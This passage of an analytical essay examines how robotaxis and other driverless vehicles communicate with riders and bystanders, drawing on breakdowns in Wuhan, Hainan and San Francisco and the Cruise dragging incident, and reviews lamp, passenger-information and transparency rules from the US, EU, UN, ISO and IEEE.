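The cause is uncertain as well. Police blamed a system malfunction. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 数智研究社's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) treats the communication breakdown as established, and adds that it triggered a minimal-risk manoeuvre that stopped the cars where they were. But FintecDaily reported in September that the company had still not disclosed the cause, even though its cars had returned to some outer districts in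 August.

The promise of staff in five minutes was the clearest false message. It might be accurate for one broken-down car on an ordinary evening, but not for more than 100 at once. If the company had 20 crews and each rescue took half an hour, the last 20 of 100 stranded cars would wait two hours before a crew even set out. Estimates based on past breakdowns fail when many cars stop together, including the more careful "This usually takes 25 minutes" from the prediction test described earlier. A car that has lost its connection cannot detect how many others have stopped, so it should not display an arrival time.

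An honest message would have saved the rider near the corner about ten minutes. It might have saved Lu much more time, because he reached the hotline and then waited nearly an hour for a specialist before calling the police. The operator could have used the screen to tell riders that the arrival time was unknown and that anyone stuck in a traffic lane should call the police at once.

Zhou's account suggests that some riders could have had a warning before the car stopped. She said her car kept announcing a problem and then stopped suddenly, more than ten minutes into the trip. If the announcements began while it was still moving, she might have wanted to get out before the car reached the elevated road. But a warning would have been much more useful with a button to end the trip, and Smith had not found one in Apollo's cars a year earlier.

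Drivers behind the stopped robotaxis could see hazard lights. TechNode (2026) describes cars stopped in fast lanes with their lights flashing, and several rear-end collisions. Carscoops describes dashcam footage of an SUV hitting a robotaxi in a centre lane. The SUV's driver said there was no time to react.

A better light would probably have made little difference. At 80 kilometres per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 70 metres to stop. If a van ahead hides the robotaxi until the driver is closer than that, no signal on the robotaxi can warn the driver in time. An earlier warning might have helped. Baidu could have marked the stopped cars in its map app, which Smith compares to Google Maps, if it still knew where they were.

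Missing information also mattered after the breakdowns. According to ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026), authorities held a driver who hit a stopped robotaxi partly liable for the crash. To contest such a ruling, a driver would need the car's record of when it stopped and when its hazard lights came on. Zhou paid the full fare. A customer service representative told City News Service that they knew of no widespread malfunction and could look into a case only with a vehicle number.

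### A cancelled trip that continued in Hainan

In July 2026, a woman named Yuan rented a Level 4 car on the Chinese island of Hainan to travel with her child and older relatives. Baidu and a car-rental company ran the service. Yuan changed the destination to a place about five kilometres away, but the system had added a charging stop that she could not remove, which meant a detour of more than 80 kilometres.

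She asked staff to change the route. According to 快科技's *租台自动驾驶汽车旅游！订单取消了车还在跑 全家被困车内下不来* (2026), the car's voice then announced that the trip had been cancelled and told the family to get out at the roadside, but the car kept going. Its screens locked except for the call function, and the SOS button connected Yuan to ordinary customer service. Staff took about two hours to arrive and said their own car did not have enough charge to take the family home. Police drove them back at around midnight.

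The rental company explained that cancelling an order does not remove a stop once the trip has begun. So the announcement was right about the booking but wrong about what the car would do next, and its instruction to get out could have led someone to open the door of a moving car. An accurate message would have been, "Your booking has ended, but the car is still driving to the charging station. Keep the doors closed."

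That would have made the ride less dangerous and might have prompted Yuan to call the police sooner, but the family still could not have stopped the car. A warning before departure would have helped more, because Yuan could have taken another car if she had known that the detour was compulsory and that even cancelling would not end it.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights at major intersections. Videos showed Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the company told the New York Times that the scale of the outage kept some of them stationary for longer, The Drive reports. The power cut also knocked out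 cellular networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that robotaxis could lose contact with their remote staff.

A rider named Riva spent about three minutes trying to reach support, gave up, and walked the last couple of blocks home, according to Fortune (2025). He guessed that the car could not handle so many people crossing. The next day, some customers saw a notice in the app that the service had paused.

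Riva had no explanation for the stop and no estimate of the wait. A message such as "Traffic lights are out across the city. Expect a long wait, and support lines are busy" would have saved him a few minutes at most, because he was close to home and could leave safely. It would have mattered more to someone who could not walk. The car would need to store such a message in advance, since a power cut can also disable the network that would deliver it.

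People outside the cars had a harder problem. Landymore's *Dozens of Robotaxis In China Stop Dead in the Middle of Roads* reports that Waymos stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times during the outage, and that employees had to fetch 64 cars. If they fetched each car once, at most 4 per cent of these stops ended that way, and most of the other cars probably drove off again. Hazard lights suggest a breakdown, so a pedestrian might have walked close in front of a car that was about to move. A sign reading "Waiting, may move at any time" would have been more accurate.

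But the sign would not have cleared the street. Axios warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be in the way after an earthquake or fire. Fire crews need the car to move, or need a quick way to move it themselves.

### Cruise, October 2023

In the most serious of these cases, on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was under it, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

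A light showing that the car was about to move would hardly have helped. The injured woman could not have got out of the way, and bystanders would have had only a few seconds and no way to keep the car still. The car needed to detect that someone was underneath it, or to stay stopped after hitting a person until somebody had checked.

Cruise's early account to journalists described the collision but left out that the car had then dragged the injured woman. With a full account, everyone else in the city could have known that a Cruise car might start moving again with a person trapped beneath it. Three weeks after the collision, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented how safe its cars were.

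## What laws and standards require

California suspended Cruise's permits only after someone had been hurt. Public bodies can also decide in advance what a driverless car must show people, but so far they have required very little. A rule requiring a signal is some evidence that officials thought the signal was worth having, but the absence of a rule is weaker evidence that they thought it wasn't, because they may have lacked data or failed to agree.

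### The American lamp proposal

On 23 October 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed amending Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 108, the national lighting rule, to allow cyan marker lamps on automated vehicles. Exterior lights on American passenger cars have for decades been limited to red brake lights, amber turn signals and white headlamps, according to Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026).

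The cyan lamps would be optional. A car that had them would carry one or two at the front, at the rear and on each side, for a total of four to eight. They would shine steadily, switch on and off together, and sit at least 15 inches above the ground. According to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, a single front or rear lamp would have to be on the car's centreline, and manufacturers could not add further cyan lights along the body.

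The lamps could be lit only while the automated system was driving and nobody in the car was expected to watch the road. Many ordinary cars can steer and brake for themselves but still need the driver to keep watching, so their lamps would stay off. A police officer who saw someone in the driver's seat reading a newspaper could therefore tell from a lit lamp that the person didn't currently have to watch the road. Mercedes-Benz tested turquoise lamps in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025 on cars whose driver may look away but has to take over when asked.

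It is less clear what the lamps would show when a remote worker drives the car, as Tesla's staff can at low speed. If the lamps went dark because a human was driving, people nearby would look for the driver behind the wheel.

NHTSA wants to help police and other road users identify self-driving cars, and to avoid a mix of company designs that could confuse or distract drivers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026) reports that the agency has not quantified any safety benefit and considers the information insufficient to require the lamps. This is a fair reading of the evidence. Surveys show that people want to recognise these cars, but experiments and street studies have found little evidence that labelling them helps pedestrians cross, and pedestrians may take advantage of cars they know to be cautious.

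The comment period closed on 25 November 2026. One fleet operator, CyberCabbie, filed a letter supporting the change, according to Targeted News Service. The lamps are still only a proposal at the federal level, and proposals like this often take several months or longer to become final.

If the lamps remain optional, pedestrians can infer less from an unlit lamp or a missing one as more cars become automated. Suppose that 100 of a city's 1,000 cars are automated and half of those have lamps. Of the 950 cars without a lit lamp, 50 are automated, or about 5 per cent, so an unlit car almost certainly has a human driver. If 600 of the cars are automated and half of those have lamps, 300 of the 700 unlit cars are automated, or 43 per cent, so a pedestrian can conclude almost nothing about whether an unlit car has a human driver. Making lamps compulsory would solve this for new cars, but NHTSA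 would need better evidence to justify the requirement.

### Lamps in other countries

SAE International's recommended practice J3134, first published in 2019, describes marker lamps for automated driving, and NHTSA based its specifications on that document. Nobody has to follow a recommended practice unless a law or contract adopts it. The American proposal would give J3134 some legal force, but only over companies that choose to fit the lamps.

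Tran and colleagues searched for rules on external signals and found only one country, Singapore, where a law aimed at automated vehicles and already in force covers such signals. The law governs trials and lets the authorities impose signalling requirements, so they can require lights on a particular trial. This is more flexible than a national lamp design but doesn't guarantee that two companies' cars will look alike.

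When Tran and colleagues wrote, China had drafted but not finalized a national standard that included specifications for marker lamps. In October 2026, Potter still described the country as studying such ideas. China's decision may matter more than the American one for robotaxi riders and pedestrians, because Baidu and Pony.ai already run large fleets there that mostly rely on the car's motion to communicate.

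The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published ISO/PAS 23735:2025, which gives ergonomic guidance on visual communication from automated vehicles to other road users and covers more than lamps that show automated mode. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a provisional document that ISO publishes before there is enough agreement for a full standard. This one advises designers and does not require any car to carry a signal.

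UN Regulation No. 149, which covers vehicle lighting, restricts projecting messages onto the road. It allows only white symbols but leaves their shape open, according to Tran and colleagues. That rules out a green walking figure but seems to allow a white zebra crossing, which is the projection most likely to lead a pedestrian into the next lane because real crossings are also white. The colour rule is easy to check with an instrument, but it doesn't control how people interpret the symbol.

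All of these rules concern vehicles on the road. A separate ISO project, ISO 4448, covers delivery and service robots on the pavement.

### Warning traffic about a stopped vehicle

Rules about broken-down vehicles are older and stricter, but they were written for vehicles with a driver present. In the United States, the driver of a stopped commercial truck has to set out warning triangles or flares, normally within ten minutes. A driverless truck has nobody to do this. Aurora, which develops such trucks, asked for a five-year exemption so that flashing amber beacons on the cab could replace the three triangles or six flares, according to PolicyRisk. Other companies with similar trucks could also use the exemption. The public could comment until 15 May 2026.

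Beacons can start flashing as soon as a truck breaks down, while triangles take minutes to set out. But a driver can place a triangle before a bend or the top of a hill to warn people who cannot yet see the truck, which a beacon on the cab can't do. In Wuhan, hazard lights similarly did little for drivers who saw the stopped robotaxis too late. A fair test of the exemption would therefore compare crashes at places with a poor view as well as on straight roads.

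### What passengers must be told

The European Union has the most direct rules for passengers. Regulation 2022/1426 sets conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it requires the vehicle to do several things for the people inside:

- give them adequate information where safe operation requires it, and about safety hazards;
- signal to them, and to other road users, that it is about to bring itself to a safe stop, for example with hazard lights;
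- let them request a minimal-risk manoeuvre to stop the vehicle;
- let them call the remote operator, if the safety of the vehicle depends on having one.

Under these duties, riders in the Wuhan breakdown would have had notice of the stop, a working way to call someone, and a way to end the trip early. The regulation would have done less about the false promise of staff in five minutes. A way to call the operator does not ensure a prompt answer, and the requirement for "adequate information" lets the company decide whether riders need an estimate of the wait.

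The regulation also allows a vehicle to set off again after a minimal-risk manoeuvre only once its own checks or a human operator have confirmed that the cause is gone. This protects the rider and the pedestrian from a car that is still faulty, but the pedestrian does not learn from it that the check is complete and the car is about to move.

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The vote did not bring the rules into force. One part, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The UN Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July. Under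 a notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from notification to object, so the regulation cannot count as adopted before late January 2027.

The other part is a global technical regulation under a separate agreement, to which the United States belongs. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists its requirements for manufacturers: a safety management system; tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads; monitoring after the vehicles enter service; and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use.

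Under this approach, the manufacturer explains the system to an authority before anyone rides in it, much as Lazar recommends for power that affects the public. Messages to riders become relevant where the safety argument depends on them. If a manufacturer argues that a car may safely stop on an elevated road because riders will stay inside, it should have to show that riders understand and follow the instruction to do so. A simulator study with frightened participants would be reasonable evidence, unlike a sentence in the user manual.

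The weakness of a safety case is that it can succeed even if the machine doesn't tell people what they want to know for reasons other than safety. A rider who waits twenty minutes in a safe parking bay is in no danger, so the safety argument doesn't require the vehicle to explain the delay, although the respect argument does.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules are meant to strengthen trust among governments, industry and the public. Proof given to an authority can justify the public's trust, but that trust will match the vehicles' reliability more closely only if people see some of the proof, such as published figures on breakdowns.

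An older UN rule, No. 157, sets detailed requirements for automated lane keeping with a driver in the seat. It specifies how the system must show whether it is on, when it must ask the driver to take over, and what happens if the driver doesn't respond. Nobody has written comparably detailed rules for a passenger who only needs to know whether to get out.

### What American rules leave open

Federal display rules in the United States are also written for drivers, and NHTSA plans to remove some of them for cars without manual controls. National Law Review's *NHTSA Adds Three Rulemakings That Will Impact Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports that the agency announced three planned sets of rule changes in September 2025, including one for lights. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) would drop the requirement to display which gear the car is in.

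The reasoning is partly sensible, because a gear display helps someone choose a gear and a rider cannot choose one. But the display also shows whether the car is about to go forwards or backwards, which a rider about to open the door would like to know. The proposal does not include a replacement display for passengers.

The October proposal would limit some requirements for turn-signal, hazard-light and headlight controls to vehicles that people can drive by hand. A rider in a car without those controls may then have to depend on the software or a remote worker to turn on the hazard lights. Claims Journal reports that in June NHTSA also proposed letting cars that people cannot drive by hand omit the brake pedal. Riders in today's Waymos are forbidden to touch the controls, but in a car without any, they could not intervene even in an emergency. This makes it more important that the car tells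 them what it is doing.

States decide how robotaxi services operate, and some have rules that partly address communication with riders. The California Public Utilities Commission, which received Waymo's passenger safety plan, requires such plans to cover how the company will teach riders about the technology, help them get in and out safely, and respond when they contact it during a ride. Each company chooses its own messages, so it can improve them quickly. But a company can also meet the requirement by telling riders much less, and riders who switch services have to learn a new set of messages.

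In January, NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on the draft global regulation, partly to work out how it might relate to later American rules. If the United States adopts a similar regulation, federal officials could ask for evidence about passenger messages without prescribing their wording.

### Levels of transparency, and a duty to disclose AI

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering society IEEE, rates the transparency of autonomous systems, from care robots to driverless cars. It gives separate ratings, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A robotaxi with excellent crash logs but an unmarked body could therefore score well for investigators and badly for pedestrians, a difference that a single overall score would hide.

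For users, the levels build up as follows:

1. written information about how the system works;
2. training material that lets users rehearse;
3. a way to ask why the system has just done something;
4. a way to ask what it would do in a given situation;
5. a continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the situation.

The blind passenger who wanted to ask "what just happened?" was asking for level 3. Waymo's screen automatically shows some of the same information, such as "yielding to pedestrians", but under a draft script, the company's voice assistant would have refused to answer the question.

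A higher level may not be better for people who don't oversee the machine. Participants in the audio study by Colley and colleagues gained no further trust from the fullest commentary, and several blind passengers wanted information on demand. For them, level 3 may be better than level 5. An operator should pick the level each group needs rather than aim for the highest. The standard allows this, since a buyer can use it to specify levels before anyone builds the system.

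Another strength of IEEE 7001 is that it defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of what the system did. A message such as "Relax. Everything is under control" does not qualify, even though riders like it. But the standard's scale for bystanders mostly covers recognising the machine as autonomous and finding out what data it collects. This information does not help a pedestrian decide whether to step off the kerb, although it is reasonable to want it. The standard is also voluntary.

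The European Union's AI Act imposes a narrow legal duty. Under Article 50, which began to apply in August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Under the Act's introductory text, providers should also take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, so a talking robot in a dementia ward may need a clearer notice than the same robot in an office.

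The Act adds little for road users. It leaves most requirements to vehicle law when AI is a safety component of an approved vehicle, so the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI probably does not apply to driving software. Even if it did, an empty driver's seat makes it obvious to anyone who looks that a machine is driving, and it is doubtful that braking for a pedestrian counts as interacting directly with them. Most importantly, people who know that a machine is driving still do not know what it will do.

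The duty is more useful for a robotaxi's voice assistant or an automated help line. A rider stranded in a traffic lane may describe the situation differently to a person than to a program, and may wait longer if they wrongly believe a person has understood them. In a robotaxi in Europe, the provider of such a system would have to make clear that it is a program.

### From many ideas to a few permitted signals

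Tran and colleagues describe a funnel in which researchers and designers explore widely, companies put a few of the ideas on the road, and regulators permit fewer still. For passenger cars, they found 29 concept designs from industry but only 10 deployments. The concepts included an Audi laser that spelled "Stop!" on the road, a Semcon car that smiled, and a Rinspeed design that projected entertainment. The national rules specific to automated vehicles are almost entirely about showing that the automation is on.

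Tran and colleagues' list of designs is probably more complete than their list of rules. They searched for designs company by company, but found rules by searching their collection of academic papers for the words "standards" and "regulations". They could have missed local rules that no researcher had cited. Still, the rules described above fit the pattern, as the table shows.

| Kind of message | What rules mostly cover | What they mostly leave open |
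|---|---|---|
| Status | Automated or not; a safe stop in progress (EU) | Whether a stopped car is waiting or broken down |
| Intention | Turn signals and brake lights, as on any car | Whether the car will yield, or move off after a pause |
| Perception | Nothing specific | Whether the car has detected a particular person |
| Reason | Safety hazards, for riders (EU) | Why a car is standing still when nobody is in danger |
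| Uncertainty | Nothing specific | How long a stop may last |
| Who can be reached | A call to the remote operator, for riders (EU) | A prompt answer, and any contact for bystanders |

Some legal requirements do cover intention. Tran and colleagues mention that Waymo added legally required reversing beeps in 2025, and a beep that starts before the car backs up is a good cue to its intention for people who can hear it. But brake lights face backwards, so a pedestrian in front of a slowing car can't see them.

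There is a good case for keeping the list of required signals short. Standards are especially urgent for abstract lights, according to a review cited by Tran and colleagues, and regulators can agree on a few signals more easily than on many. A car's software can also determine for certain whether it is in control, but whether it will yield depends on traffic that may change in the next second. About a third of participants in Leeds were on the road after a yielding light failed, and nobody knows how often such lights would be wrong on real streets. A marker lamp is much less likely to draw anyone in front of a car.

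It is easier for regulators to add a signal later than to withdraw one that millions of people have learned to trust. Not every proposal deserved to be adopted. Kiwibot, for instance, explored using its delivery robots as moving billboards. The ads would compete with safety messages for the same few seconds of attention.

One objection is that the process of setting standards has favoured signals that are easy to specify. An inspector can measure a lamp's colour and height in a garage, but has to watch a car in traffic to learn whether it yields when it signals that it will. The resulting standard covers the message that participants in crossing experiments found least helpful. Tran and colleagues report that supporters of richer signals also argue that a car could communicate better than a human driver, by showing things that people cannot read from a driver's face.

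Narrow rules can also make it harder to gather the evidence needed for broader ones. NHTSA lacks the evidence to require even a marker lamp, and evidence on intention cues will remain limited if lighting law makes them hard to put on real cars. Waymo's roof icons show that American law permits some cues, but one company's tests of its own icons are a poor basis for a national rule.

Limiting the number of signals seems right, but making automated mode the main one seems premature. A warning that a stationary car is about to pull away would be a better candidate for the next rule. If it comes on by mistake, a pedestrian waits on the kerb unnecessarily, whereas a false yielding signal can bring them into the road. The danger is that the warning fails to come on, because people who have learned to expect it may think it is safe to cross when the light is off.

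A regulator could gauge that danger by letting one city's fleet fit the same warning to a random half of its cars for a year. Operators would report how often a car moved off without the warning, how often the warning came on but the car did not move, and how often someone was in front of the car when it began to move. Comparing the two halves would also show whether people had become less careful around cars without the warning.
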